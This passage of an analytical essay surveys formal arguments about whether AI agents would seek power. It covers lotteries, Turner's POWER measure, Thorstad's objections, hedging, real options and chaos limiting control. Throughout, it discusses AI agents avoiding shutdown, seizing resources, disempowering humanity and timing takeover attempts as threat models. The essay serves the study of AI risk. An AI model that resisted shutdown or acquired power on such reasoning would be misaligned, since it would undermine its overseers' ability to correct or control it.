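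Similarity between the outcomes of different acts has the opposite effect. In the four-outcome version of the coin example, suppose the utilities of X by lever and X by coin have a correlation of 0.9, and likewise for Y. The coin's chance of being best then falls from 30% to 13%, while each lever setting's rises to 43%. The coin's 13% is below the 25% minimum in Proposition 5, whose proof requires independent acts. If the correlation were perfect, the agent would not care how X or Y came about, and the coin would never be best, as in the small-world version. An agent that cares mostly about results should therefore lean more strongly towards control than in Gallow's grand-world model.

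The assumption that utilities are symmetric around their average also matters. Tarsney models ignorance without assuming symmetry or independence. He distinguishes agents that are "hard to please", which find most outcomes close to the worst possible, from agents that are "easy to please", which find most close to the best.

The three-act example has six outcomes. Suppose exactly one of them is good and the rest are worthless. The best act is then the one that might lead to the good outcome. The act with three outcomes includes it half the time, and the act with one outcome includes it only a sixth of the time, so the agent tends to favour less predictable acts. If exactly one outcome is bad instead, and the agent chooses at random between equally good acts, the tilt towards predictability is stronger than in Gallow's model. Tarsney requires every assignment of utilities to be possible, which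 rules out both cases but allows distributions arbitrarily close to them.

| How the observer models the goals | One outcome | Two outcomes | Three outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, bell curve | 0.375 | 0.324 | 0.301 |
| Independent, uniform | 0.394 | 0.315 | 0.292 |
| Bell curve, correlation of 0.9 within each act | 0.336 | 0.333 | 0.331 |
| One good outcome out of six | 0.167 | 0.333 | 0.500 |
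| One bad outcome out of six | 0.417 | 0.333 | 0.250 |

Ignorance alone is not enough to decide which row to use. Agents with some of the strange goals Gallow gives as examples, such as reshaping the Earth into a tetrahedron, seem hard to please because very few outcomes would satisfy them.

In *All of J. Dmitri Gallow's Comments + Replies*, Gallow told a critic that he had chosen "the most natural way of distributing probabilities I could come up with". He was trying to be charitable to the instrumental convergence thesis, and he asked anyone who rejected his distribution to say which one would make power-seeking likely. The demand is fair, because people who predict an agent's behavior without knowing its goals need a distribution too. The Gaussian process is one answer, though its predictions depend on which outcomes count as similar.

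His reply is weaker against critics who reject the whole approach. The commenter who objected to independence also argued that the only non-arbitrary distribution is the one that training AI systems actually produces. Gallow raises a similar concern in the paper, that an agent trained for a task is more likely to want to do that task than to have some arbitrary goal, but he sets it aside for the sake of argument. He too concludes that researchers need to study what desires future AI systems are likely to have. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne suggest also assuming more about the environment, since AI systems that developers kept destroying and replacing might have stronger reasons to seek power.

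AlphaGo played cautiously, while the similar program trained to predict the score took gambles, which shows how much training can matter. An observer who treated both programs' goals as random would have made the same prediction for each.

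## The view that agents want control, and predictability only as part of it

Predictable acts are useful to an agent because it can reject the ones whose outcomes it dislikes. Tarsney has a general account of power along these lines, in which an agent has more power when it can choose from a wider range of lotteries (probability distributions over outcomes). An agent that cannot influence the outcome has only one lottery, whether that outcome is certain or random. On this view, predictability helps an agent only as far as it widens the agent's choice.

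### Power as a set of lotteries

Tarsney represents a situation as a decision tree, in which some branches depend on the agent's choices and others on chance. A contingency plan specifies what the agent will do at every choice it might face. Each plan produces one lottery over the final outcomes, and the agent's power is the set of lotteries its plans can produce.

If there are three possible outcomes, A, B and C, every lottery over them is a point in a triangle. The corners are the certain outcomes, and the center is an equal chance of each. An agent that can secure either A or B can also choose between them by flipping a coin with any bias, so it can reach every lottery on the edge from A to B. An agent that can secure any of the three can reach every lottery in the triangle.

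Tarsney works out which situations agents would choose by drawing their utilities at random, as before, and leaving out agents that are indifferent between all outcomes. He calls a kind of power strictly convergent if an agent choosing between two situations is more likely to pick the one with more of it, and absolutely convergent if the agent does so with probability 1. In both cases, this must hold for every distribution of goals that meets his conditions.

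One situation gives more power than another by inclusion if it offers all the same lotteries and at least one more. By Proposition 1, power in this sense is strictly but not absolutely convergent. The extra lotteries can't hurt, because the agent can ignore them, and they help some agents. In the triangle, a straight line can always separate an extra lottery from the smaller set, and some goal favors everything on the extra lottery's side of that line. Goals very close to that one also favor the extra lottery, so together they have a positive probability.

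For example, an agent choosing between the edge from A to B and the whole triangle strictly prefers the triangle if C is its favorite outcome, which is true a third of the time, and is otherwise indifferent. Tarsney's agents choose at random when indifferent, so this agent picks the triangle two thirds of the time.

Interiority is a stronger relation, which requires the smaller set to lie inside the larger one without touching its boundary. Proposition 2 shows that power in this sense is absolutely convergent. The proof starts from the agent's best lottery in the smaller set. Because that lottery is not on the larger set's boundary, the agent can move a little probability from an outcome it likes less to one it likes more and stay within the larger set. This works for any agent that prefers some outcome to another.

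Gallow objects that if "power" just means being able to pursue one's ends without giving anything up, it is useful by definition, and Tarsney's result is uninteresting. Tarsney replies that his propositions also show that agents may give something up, or run some risk, to gain power. The propositions cover several means on Bostrom's list as well, such as survival. An agent that survives usually has many lotteries to choose from, including roughly the only one it would have if destroyed, which it could get by doing nothing.

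### How noise affects agents with more or less power

Tarsney's results have implications for noise, though he does not discuss it. Suppose an agent can secure any of three outcomes. Then a fault develops, so that 20% of the time its choice has no effect and each outcome is equally likely. Every outcome now has at least a 1 in 15 chance, whatever the agent does. The set of lotteries it can choose shrinks to a smaller triangle that touches none of the original triangle's edges, so by Proposition 2, every agent that is not indifferent prefers the noiseless world.

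If utilities are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the best of three outcomes averages 0.75 and a random one averages 0.5. The noise therefore lowers the agent's average from 0.75 to 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.70.

If the agent is instead stuck with A whatever it does, the same noise sometimes gives it B or C. It gains if B and C are better than A on average, which is true for half of all goals, and its average utility stays at 0.5. An agent that can secure A or B, but not C, falls in between. It gains only if C is its favorite and beats the second-best outcome by more than the second-best beats the worst. The probability of this is 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6.

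| Outcomes the agent can secure | Average utility without noise | Average utility with noise | Share of goals that gain from noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1/2 |
| Two | 0.67 | 0.63 | 1/6 |
| Three | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0 |

The noise is the same in each row, so agents that already have more power dislike it more. Noise makes the world less predictable for all three agents, but it lowers average utility only for those that had some control without it.

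The figure of one half for the stuck agent depends on how utilities are distributed. If exactly one of the three outcomes is good, A is probably not the good one, so two thirds of stuck agents gain from the noise. Two thirds lose if exactly one outcome is bad. So if we know nothing about an agent's goals, we can't tell whether it would prefer certainty or chance in a world it cannot control.

### Why free information adds power

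Information can make the world more predictable to an agent without changing the world. In Tarsney's framework, such information either enlarges the agent's set of lotteries or leaves it the same.

For example, a perfect forecast lets the walker take the umbrella only on wet days. The walker then has a 60% chance of carrying the umbrella and staying dry, and a 40% chance of leaving it at home and staying dry. No mixture of always taking it and never taking it could achieve this, because any chance of staying dry without the umbrella would come with a chance of getting wet. The walker can still ignore the forecast and use either of those plans, so the forecast takes away no options.

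This is closely related to Good's theorem. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that an agent maximizing expected utility never does worse, on average, by collecting free information before deciding. According to *Janina Hosiasson and the value of evidence* (2024), Frank Ramsey had anticipated the result in an unpublished note and Janina Hosiasson in a 1931 article.

The theorem covers only information that an agent can get without using up time or resources. An agent whose only option is A still gains nothing from a perfect forecast of the noise, because it has no other lottery to choose. But an agent with several options can gain power by studying its surroundings instead of changing them.

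### Choices that power does not settle

Real options usually open some possibilities and close others, so neither option's set of lotteries includes the other's. Tarsney therefore also compares sets after relabeling their outcomes. Being able to secure either A or B then gives more power than being stuck with C, because relabeling C as A makes the smaller set part of the larger one. In such cases, an agent is at least as likely to choose the larger set as the smaller one (Proposition 3), and strictly more likely if the relabeled set lies in the larger one's interior (Proposition 4).

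Many pairs of situations still cannot be compared. By Proposition 5, no complete ranking of situations, by power or anything else, can predict which of two situations an agent is more likely to choose under every distribution that meets Tarsney's conditions. His proof uses a choice between two kinds of influence over four outcomes. A veto lets the agent rule out one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. A boost lets it raise one outcome's probability to 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each.

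| Agent | Expected utility of the veto | Expected utility of the boost |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please (one outcome worth 0, the rest 1) | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please (one outcome worth 1, the rest 0) | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An agent prefers the veto if its two middle outcomes are together worth more than its best and worst combined. This is true exactly half the time if utilities are independent and uniform. An observer who does not know whether agents tend to be easy or hard to please cannot predict which option they will favor.

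One can still define a complete measure of power. Tarsney gives the example of averaging, across all sets of outcomes, the highest probability the agent can give each set. The veto and the boost both score about 0.65 on this measure, yet agents that are easy to please choose the veto and agents that are hard to please choose the boost. Predictability does not explain the difference either, because both options leave the same amount to chance by Gallow's measure, which adds up the squared probabilities.

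### Keeping options open

Tarsney's closest predecessors are Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. Their agent moves between states, receives a reward in each, and discounts later rewards by a factor γ per step. They define the power of a state s as

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V*(s) − R(s)]

V*(s) is the highest total discounted reward the agent can collect starting from s, and the average is over random reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for s itself, because the agent is already in s and can't affect that reward. The factor in front converts the total into an average per step. With rewards drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, a shutdown state that the agent can never leave has a POWER of 1/2, the same value as the fixed world. A state where the agent can either stay or move to one other state and stay there has a POWER of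 2/3, the same value as the perfect lever.

Their central theorem is about an agent choosing between, say, a left door and a right door. Suppose the paths behind the right door include a copy of those behind the left door, with different states in the same arrangement, and the agent can reach each set of states only through its own door. If a reward function makes the left door better, swapping the rewards of the matching states makes the right door better. So among all the ways of rearranging a given set of rewards, at least as many favor the right door as the left.

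A related result covers agents that care only about their long-run average reward. In the video game Pac-Man, dying leads to a single "game over" state, while staying alive keeps thousands of other states within reach. For most reward functions, one of those states will be better than "game over". Turner and colleagues argue that agents would tend to avoid shutdown for the same reason, though they caution that this doesn't prove that superintelligent AI would seek power.

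Having more power is not always best, even in their model. In one small environment, an action leading to a state with a POWER of 3/4 is best for only a third of random goals. The other action leads to a state with a POWER of 2/3 and is best for the remaining two thirds, because the state with more POWER is a detour for most goals.

Their definition also assumes that the agent knows the best policy. They point out that some policy picks the winning lottery ticket, but it seems wrong to say that a buyer therefore has the power to win. They offer a second definition that counts only what the agent knows how to do, so an agent gains power as it learns how its world responds. Power in this sense also depends on predictability, because the agent has to know what each action will do.

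Turner and colleagues note that irregular randomness can stop their theorem from applying. Suppose shutting down always leads to C, while an agent that stays active can choose A or B but gets the other one 10% of the time. The theorem doesn't apply here because no relabeling of the outcomes turns a certain C into one of the active agent's lotteries. If the agent's utilities for the three outcomes are independent and uniform, it stays active 63% of the time. But if exactly one of the outcomes is bad, it shuts down two thirds of the time, whenever the bad outcome is A or B, because staying active would carry a 10% risk of getting it. Many agents would then give up control for a predictable result.

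### Absolute power

An agent has absolute power if it can bring about any outcome with certainty. The world is then both completely under its control and completely predictable to it, because it can choose any outcome and, once it has chosen, knows what will happen. As with the perfect lever, an outsider may still be unable to predict the outcome.

Absolute power avoids the problem raised by Proposition 5, because it includes every lottery that any other situation could offer. No agent that maximizes expected utility could do better in another situation, whether it is easy or hard to please. No agent is likely to have absolute power in practice, but near-absolute power is almost as good. If the noise in the three-outcome example were 1% instead of 20%, the agent would average 0.7475, compared with 0.75 under absolute power.

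Tarsney therefore thinks instrumental convergence is most useful for predicting agents that have a good chance of near-absolute power. He expects it to be much less informative if AI systems enter a world with many competing powers, as people do today. Even the most powerful people cannot hope for absolute power, and pursuing more power is risky and rules out some attractive options, such as a quiet private life. In such a world, most choices would resemble the one between the veto and the boost. His definition also leaves open whether one agent's power comes at another's expense.

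His results also assume that agents care only about outcomes, not how they come about. An agent that disliked seeking power strongly enough might refuse absolute power, so no kind of power would be absolutely convergent. In Gallow's grand-world decisions, each outcome includes the act that led to it, so two acts share no outcomes and neither can include the other's lotteries. Propositions 1 and 2 then do not apply to choices between them. Tarsney suggests that agents might still have a weaker tendency towards power, since an observer who knows nothing about an agent has no more reason to expect it to dislike power than to like it, but he leaves the question to future work.

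### Thorstad's objections

In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) argues that theorems like these give little support to the claim that AI will disempower humanity. In his June 2026 paper, he says the argument for that claim requires a wide range of intelligent agents to be likely to pursue something so far that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

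Turner and colleagues prove the much weaker claim that keeping options open and avoiding shutdown are best for most goals. An agent could have a lot of power in their sense and use it to help people or save whales. Gallow argues that disempowering people could even reduce the agent's options, since there would be fewer agents to interact with.

The objection about degree also applies to Tarsney's results. Proposition 2 implies that every agent with preferences would prefer no noise, but in the three-outcome example removing it is worth only 0.05 on average. If people were the source of the noise, the agent would have some reason to restrain them, but a modest disadvantage of doing so or a mild concern for their freedom could outweigh it. Tarsney doesn't claim to have shown more. He thinks that even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent will seek power would be worrying. He most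 wants to know how likely such an agent is to seek power when it would probably fail and would lose a lot by failing.

Thorstad also objects that the theorems describe agents clever enough to overpower humanity but too simple to understand why they shouldn't. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible. It refused to consider giving everyone tumors to speed up the research. Its refusal is good evidence that such models understand moral reasons, but weak evidence of how an agent would act, because the question was hypothetical. Thorstad accepts that an agent could understand moral reasons without being motivated by them, and asks those who expect catastrophe to argue that the motivation will be missing.

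Thorstad's most important objection is to counting rearranged goals. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. Swapping the two values would make him a robber, but that does not mean he could easily have become one. Similarly, even if most rearrangements of an AI system's goals favor avoiding shutdown, it doesn't follow that developers are likely to produce a system with such goals.

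He makes a similar point about Benson-Tilsen and Soares, whose model divides the universe into regions. Their agent strips resources from a region whenever it can gain more by using them elsewhere. Whether that hurts people depends on how much weight the agent gives to the region where they live. If developers made that weight high enough, the agent would move resources towards people.

Two earlier papers contain partial replies. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, show that agents don't have to act optimally to have these tendencies. Their decision-making only has to be retargetable, meaning that changing a setting, such as the reward function, can redirect it towards different outcomes. This extends the theorems to many imperfect agents, including ones that learn from experience. But it doesn't answer Thorstad's point about developers,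 because developers choose the settings.

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, account for training by considering rearrangements of rewards that leave every reward the agent received in training unchanged. One such rearrangement swaps the reward for shutdown with the reward for a state the agent can keep returning to. The agent can collect the reward for that state repeatedly but the reward for shutdown only once, so if it cares enough about later rewards, the swap gives it a reason to avoid shutdown.

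This reply is better because it shows that training can leave room for goals that favor avoiding shutdown, but it does not show that an agent is as likely to learn those goals as any others that fit its training. Thorstad expects capable systems trained on a broad range of situations to generalize more sensibly, much as people do. How likely an agent is to learn these goals depends on how real systems generalize, so counting the goals that fit the training data cannot settle the question.

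Thorstad's remaining objection is that the threat might be easy to remove. Developers could replace the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can move around in but never leave. Suppose Dreamland has 97 states and the agent has three alternatives. If all 100 rewards are independent draws from the same distribution, the best state is in Dreamland 97% of the time, so most agents would choose Dreamland. Defenders of the theorem can reply that Dreamland's states are much alike, so agents would value them similarly. If all 97 states have the same reward, Dreamland is best only a quarter of the time. But this reply requires assumptions about which states agents value alike, like those Gallow's critics made about the patterns in the sand.

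In Tarsney's argument for survival, an agent in Dreamland can no longer affect anything outside it, while one that stays out can still choose to leave the world alone. If the agent cares only about the outside world, entering Dreamland leaves it with one lottery that it could have had anyway, so the argument does not require counting Dreamland's states.

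## The view that power is a hedge against an unpredictable world

Noise makes power less effective, but it can also be a reason to want power. An agent that doesn't know what will happen may want spare money, time or equipment in case its plan fails, whereas one that knew exactly could gather only the few things its plan required. Levinstein and Rushing (2023) argue in *Robustness and Resource Control* that power is useful to almost any agent because of this need to cope with surprises.

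### Three meanings of power

Levinstein and Rushing think arguments about AI risk use the word "power" for three different things. One is resource control, the ability to allocate or withhold things that matter to people, including money, oxygen and other people's labor. The US president has a lot of it. Control of one of Jupiter's moons would not count, however useful the moon might be to an AI system, because people don't depend on it.

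Goal robustness means being able to achieve a particular goal even if circumstances change. A chess player in the opening cannot foresee how the game will end, so she takes control of the center, which helps against most replies. Near the end, with few pieces left, she can often calculate a direct route to checkmate.

Goal-agnostic power is usefulness for many goals, as judged by an observer who doesn't know which of them the agent has. Models with random goals measure this kind of power. Survival scores very high, while being president scores lower because it would get in the way of someone who wanted to play professional baseball or avoid reporters. Taking the observer's ignorance into account is useful for forecasting, but the agent has no reason to care about that ignorance.

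On this view, agents converge on robustness because they can rarely plan every step toward a distant goal. What makes a plan robust depends on the agent's goal and abilities. Money does little for someone who wants to become a monk, and a car helps a commuter only if they can drive. So an agent may seek robustness without seeking control of the resources people need.

Levinstein and Rushing's main example is an AI system that wants to calculate digits of π. *Institutional AI* (2026) gives the usual view that such a system would have reason to acquire unlimited physical resources and eliminate potential threats. Levinstein and Rushing reply that a galaxy filled with computers might be fragile, since rival AI systems or cosmic events could destroy it. The system might prefer to spread hardy engineered microbes that calculate π. It might also help maintain an economy that keeps producing and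 improving chips, rather than seize the chip factories.

The economy is a more reassuring example than the microbes, which could use up a lot of matter that people want. Levinstein and Rushing accept that a takeover might be among the best plans if people threatened the system's survival or if the system needed large amounts of a material that people also need. They personally estimate a 25% chance that an advanced AI system would pursue power in a way that threatens humanity's existence.

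Robustness also matters to fewer agents than their argument suggests, and it matters most to those with goals they can finish. In a footnote, they allow that a fragile plan with a small chance of extreme success can be rational. An agent that maximizes the expected number of digits would prefer a 50% chance of producing 10 trillion digits to a 99% chance of producing 1 trillion.

### What a backup plan is worth

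Levinstein and Rushing imagine two people taking a bus to the airport. Only one has money for a taxi if the bus breaks down. She has more power because she can adapt her plan.

Suppose the trip is worth 100, and setting aside the taxi money costs 5 whether or not she uses it. If the bus fails with probability p, a traveller without the money gets 100(1 − p) on average, while one with the money always gets 95. The money is therefore worth setting aside only if the bus fails more than 5% of the time. A traveller with a perfect forecast would set it aside only on days when the bus was going to fail, and would average 100 − 5p.

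| Chance that the bus fails | Without taxi money | With taxi money | With a forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 95 | 100 |
| 5% | 95 | 95 | 99.75 |
| 20% | 80 | 95 | 99 |
| 100% | 0 | 95 | 95 |

In Tarsney's framework, the money gives the traveller one more lottery she can choose, in which she is certain to arrive. This makes her arrival predictable, even though a bystander still can't tell whether she will come by bus or taxi.

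An agent with a known goal in a fully predictable world would not need a reserve, but it would still need the resources it was certain to use. If the bus was sure to run, the taxi money would be wasted. If the bus was sure to fail, the traveller would plan to take a taxi from the start, and the money would be worth more than in any other row, even though nothing is uncertain.

Extra resources do not always make a plan more robust. Levinstein and Rushing point out that traffic can delay both a bus and a taxi, while a train depends on the track. If half of the bus failures came from traffic that would also stop a taxi, the taxi money would be worth having only if the bus failed more than 10% of the time.

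Each additional backup also adds less than the one before. Suppose the trip is worth 100, the bus and every backup each fail 20% of the time, independently, and each backup costs 5. The first backup adds 0.2 × 0.8 × 100 = 16, but the second adds only 3.2, so the traveller should stop at one. If the trip were worth 10,000, she should stop at four. An agent that only wants a hedge may therefore want few resources, unless the stakes are very high or backups cost almost nothing. Thorstad cites Gallow's similar point that a bias towards preserving options is not a bias towards making them as secure as possible.

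*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that extra options are sure to be harmless only if acquiring them uses up nothing and the existing options keep their value. In practice, acquiring resources takes time and can provoke a response. If the traveller stole the taxi money and had a 10% chance of being stopped and missing her flight, the theft would leave her with 90 − 5 = 85. Even if she had no objection to stealing, she would do better by stealing only if the bus failed more than 15% of the time.

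### Uncertainty about one's own goals

Levinstein and Rushing's robust agent has a fixed goal, but an agent might also want to keep its options open because it does not know what it will want later. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied choices between sets of options, such as menus, from which a person will later pick one item. A diner who is sure that she will order steak gains nothing if the menu also has fish. Kreps allowed for a diner who strictly prefers the menu with both dishes to either dish alone. He showed that her choices can be explained as those of someone uncertain about her future tastes. The value of a menu M is then

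V(M) = Σ max u(x, s)

The sum is over her possible future tastes s, and the maximum for each taste is over the items x on the menu. The function u includes the weight she gives to each taste. Suppose she is as likely to value steak at 10 and fish at 4 as the reverse. A menu with only one of the dishes is worth 7 on average, but a menu with both is worth 10.

The POWER measure of Turner and colleagues has the same form, but its average over reward functions represents an observer's uncertainty about the agent's goal. An agent that is sure of its goal therefore has no reason to maximize POWER, though one that is unsure of its future goals has a reason to maximize a similar average.

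*Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 2001) extended the theory to agents that sometimes prefer to commit themselves by limiting their options, such as a dieter who chooses a restaurant that serves no dessert. An AI system that expected its goals to change for the worse, by its present standards, might also want fewer options after the change. The paper also builds on a later interpretation of Kreps's model, in which people value flexibility because they can't foresee everything that might happen.

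People differ in how much they value flexibility. In Dean and McNeill's *Preference for Flexibility and Random Choice* (2014), subjects chose between menus of contracts for a task that took real effort, and 48% strictly preferred flexibility.

### Learning before choosing

Being able to choose later is useful only if the agent will know more by then. In *Flexibility and Uncertainty*, Jones and Ostroy (1984) relate the value of flexibility to how much information an agent expects to receive. They use this relationship to help explain why people hold cash and put off investments they cannot reverse.

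Suppose a risk-neutral agent can take a sure 0.5 or a prospect that is equally likely to pay 0.5 + d or 0.5 − d. If it must choose before it learns the result, it expects 0.5 whatever d is. If it sees the result first, it takes the prospect when the result is good and the sure 0.5 when it is bad, so it expects

½(0.5 + d) + ½(0.5) = 0.5 + d/2

Volatility then helps, because the agent can take the gains and refuse the losses. With a signal that is right 75% of the time, the agent gets half of this benefit, and its expected payoff is 0.5 + d/4.

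Economists call the value of being able to delay or abandon an investment its real option value. Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, gives the example of a firm that can build a factory for $800. The factory makes one widget a year forever at no further cost. A widget sells for $100 now, and next year the price will move permanently to $150 or $50, with equal chances. At an interest rate of 10%, building now is worth $300 after the $800 cost. Waiting a year and building only if the price rises is worth ½ × $850/1.1, or about $386, so being able to wait is worth $86.

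Widening or narrowing the price change shows how much uncertainty matters.

| Price next year | Value of building now | Value of waiting a year |
|---|---|---|
| $100 for certain | $300 | $273 |
| $75 or $125 | $300 | $273 |
| $50 or $150 | $300 | $386 |
| $25 or $175 | $300 | $511 |

At a price of $75, the firm would still want the factory, so learning the price wouldn't change its decision and waiting would only lose a year's revenue. If the price could swing more widely, waiting would let the firm avoid a bad investment. This is true even if the firm doesn't dislike risk. Pindyck notes that the firm could cancel out the price risk by trading futures, but building now would still be worth only $300 and the firm should still wait.

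Uncertainty therefore makes the opportunity to invest more valuable but can reduce actual investment. Pindyck suggests that this helps explain why oil companies in the mid-1980s paid more than ever for land with oil but spent less on developing it. Oil prices had fallen by then but seemed more uncertain.

An uncertain AI system might similarly acquire access, money or information while putting off irreversible actions. An attempt to take over the world would be very hard to reverse, so uncertainty about its success could be a reason to wait. Waiting is less attractive if a rival might act first, as Pindyck notes about firms. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* suggests that classic arguments about AI risk rely heavily on the assumption that AI systems could take over very easily and in many ways. Without that assumption, an AI system's choice becomes much more complex, partly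 because of the value of waiting.

### Wanting reserves without wanting uncertainty

Uncertainty can raise the value of extra power without making the agent better off. When the bus becomes less reliable, the traveller's taxi money is worth more to her, but she is worse off. She would prefer a bus that always ran, even though she would lose the benefit of having a reserve. The firm, by contrast, was better off with wider price swings, which also made extra power more valuable to it, because the average price stayed the same and the firm could refuse to build when the price was low.

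The same is true of people who save because their income is uncertain. Suppose someone earns $100 this year and will earn $100 next year, with no interest, and values each year's spending by its logarithm. She has no reason to save. If next year's income is instead equally likely to be $50 or $150, she should save about $11, and she is worse off even though her average income is the same. *Precautionary Saving in the Small and in the Large* (Kimball, 1989) developed a measure of this motive analogous to the standard measure of risk aversion. A person can be risk-averse without having this motive to save. If her utility is a quadratic function of spending, uncertainty about next year's income doesn't change the expected benefit of saving another dollar, so she saves nothing extra.

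Even an agent that values every unit of reward equally can have reason to hold a reserve if running out of resources would end its activities. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (2025) studies this "survival pressure". A company faces it, for example, if bankruptcy would end its earnings. An agent with a 10% chance of ruin in each period lasts 10 periods on average, and a reserve that cut the risk to 5% would raise that to 20. But the pressure can also make agents seek risk, for instance when only a gamble could save them.

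### Whether predictability would reduce power-seeking

If agents want power as a hedge, they may seek less of it in a more predictable world. The traveller, for example, can set aside less taxi money if the bus becomes reliable. If the bus still fails 20% of the time but she gets a forecast of when, she sets aside taxi money on one day in five instead of every day.

The view that power is a hedge does not hold for a goal that can always use more resources. Suppose a system that calculates digits of π has 100 computers and keeps 20 in reserve in case others fail. If failures stopped, it would use those 20 as well, but another computer would still produce more digits. Each computer would also be more useful than before, because it would never break down.

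Better forecasts can also increase the number of attempts to gain power, since they encourage attempts that would succeed while deterring those that would fail. Suppose the system can try to seize 50 computers, but each attempt uses up resources worth 20 computers whether or not it succeeds. An attempt is then worthwhile on average only if its chance of success is above 40%. If the chance is 30% and the system can't tell which attempts will work, it never tries. With a perfect forecast, it tries in the 30% of cases where it will succeed. If the chance is 60%, the forecast reduces attempts, because the system would always try without it but tries only 60% of the time with it.

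What the agent can predict also matters. An agent certain that people will leave it running has no need to guard against being switched off, but one equally certain that they will switch it off has a stronger reason to resist than one that is unsure.

Wanting ever more resources would not by itself lead a system to disempower people, because the system might also care about them. That care would not stop it in the case Thorstad calls "rapid swamping", in which an agent could value further progress on some goal enough to outweigh the harm of disempowering humanity.

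Developers could also try to limit an agent's appetite for resources. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) describes an agent that would rather have modest, reliable pay than gamble on acquiring far more by unsanctioned means. It values a change of x dollars in its own resources at −exp(−0.01x), unless its developers or operator choose a rate other than 0.01. Such an agent would prefer a sure $70 to a coin toss for $1,000, or even for $1 billion, because either toss is worth only about $69 to it. But it would still want a reserve if its income were uncertain. If it valued each year's spending in this way and faced the same uncertain income as the saver, it would save about $6, and it would save nothing if its income became certain.

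## Whether chaos limits control or gives it leverage

The traveller had a perfect forecast for her bus, but no agent can have one for every event. In a chaotic system, tiny differences grow exponentially, so long-range forecasts fail even if nothing happens by chance and the forecaster knows all the rules. Some researchers conclude that chaos limits what any agent can achieve, however intelligent it is. Others reply that this sensitivity also makes the system easy to influence.

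### Twelve bounces of a pinball

The argument that chaos limits control comes from AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI. In *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, Heninger (2023) considers a ball bouncing between three round disks on a flat, frictionless table. The player launches the ball once and tries to keep it between the disks for as long as possible.

Suppose the ball's path is off by a small distance db when it reaches a disk of radius R. The ball then hits a slightly different part of the curved edge. In a nearly head-on collision, the edge there is tilted by an extra angle of db/R, and the ball leaves in a direction that differs by twice that angle. By the time it has crossed a gap of length L to the next disk, its path is off by at least

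(2L/R) × db

With R = 2 cm and L = 5 cm, the error grows at least fivefold at each bounce. In 12 bounces, an error of 10⁻¹⁰ meters, about the width of an atom, grows by a factor of 5¹², or 244 million, to 2.4 cm. That is more than the radius of a disk, so a ball that should have hit the center of a disk could miss it.

The arithmetic is right but understates the growth, because Heninger leaves out the error in direction that the ball carries from one bounce to the next. For a ball bouncing straight back and forth between two disks, including that error raises the growth factor to about 6.9 per bounce. An atom-sized error then reaches 2 cm after 10 bounces.

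Heninger's reason for starting with an error the width of an atom is weaker. He argues that Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, which limits how precisely an object can have both a position and a velocity, rules out anything smaller. But this limit matters less for heavier objects. For an 80-gram ball moving at one meter per second, it would allow an initial error of about 10⁻¹⁷ meters, small enough to predict about 22 bounces if the error grows fivefold with each bounce. Heat and rough surfaces would limit the launch's precision well before the uncertainty principle did. The exact starting error matters little, though, because measuring a thousand times more precisely adds only about four bounces.

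Heninger infers that skill has a ceiling, because an agent that cannot predict what will happen cannot plan a strategy that performs consistently well. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, extend this to chaotic systems in general, where they expect diminishing returns to intelligence. Their main example is the weather, where detailed simulations do worse than a guess from historical averages after about 10 days. They allow that the statistics of a chaotic system are often predictable, and that a superintelligent agent might predict them better than people can.

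AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) compares three games. Almost everyone can learn to force a draw at tic-tac-toe, so no machine can do much better. In chess, the best programs have beaten the best human players since 1997. In pinball, nobody can plan the next shot if the ball bounces more than a few times before it returns, and more intelligence would not help.

### Branwen's reply

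The writer Gwern Branwen objected that Heninger had proved something about prediction and then drawn a conclusion about skill. The calculation leaves out anything a player does after the launch. Heninger would have drawn the same conclusion if the error had taken 120 bounces to grow instead of 12, which suggests that the conclusion doesn't depend on the number. Expert players keep real pinballs in play for far longer than 12 bounces.

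Branwen proposes instead that faster correction, better prediction and stronger intervention can substitute for one another. An agent that reacts fast enough can manage with poor predictions and weak interventions, because it corrects errors while they are still small. For example, tokamaks, experimental fusion reactors that use magnetic fields to hold a hot, turbulent plasma, have control systems that are very fast but not very intelligent.

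An agent may not need to predict the chaotic part of its world. If one action leads into chaos and another reliably earns the highest reward, the agent can always choose the reliable one without learning how the chaos works. An agent that cared only about its pinball score could also ignore the rules, for instance by steering the ball with a magnet or reprogramming the machine.

Branwen also argued that sensitivity is a source of power. If a butterfly can cause a hurricane by flapping its wings, a flap at some other point could prevent one. In Heninger's game, moving the ball by a thousandth of a millimeter shifts its path by 1.6 cm six bounces later.

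But any error in the player's measurement of the ball's position grows at the same rate. If the player knows the position only to within a thousandth of a millimeter, the forecast for the sixth bounce is also uncertain by 1.6 cm, and the player cannot tell whether the push will help or hurt. A player who knew the position a hundred times more precisely could aim the sixth bounce to within 0.16 mm. So small pushes give an agent control only if its measurements are much finer than its pushes.

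A system can be very sensitive in some places without being very insensitive in others, contrary to Branwen's claim. Every bounce between Heninger's disks multiplies the error at least fivefold, wherever the ball hits. A real pinball table has less sensitive regions because of its ramps and flippers, but chaos does not guarantee such regions.

### Von Neumann's plan for the weather

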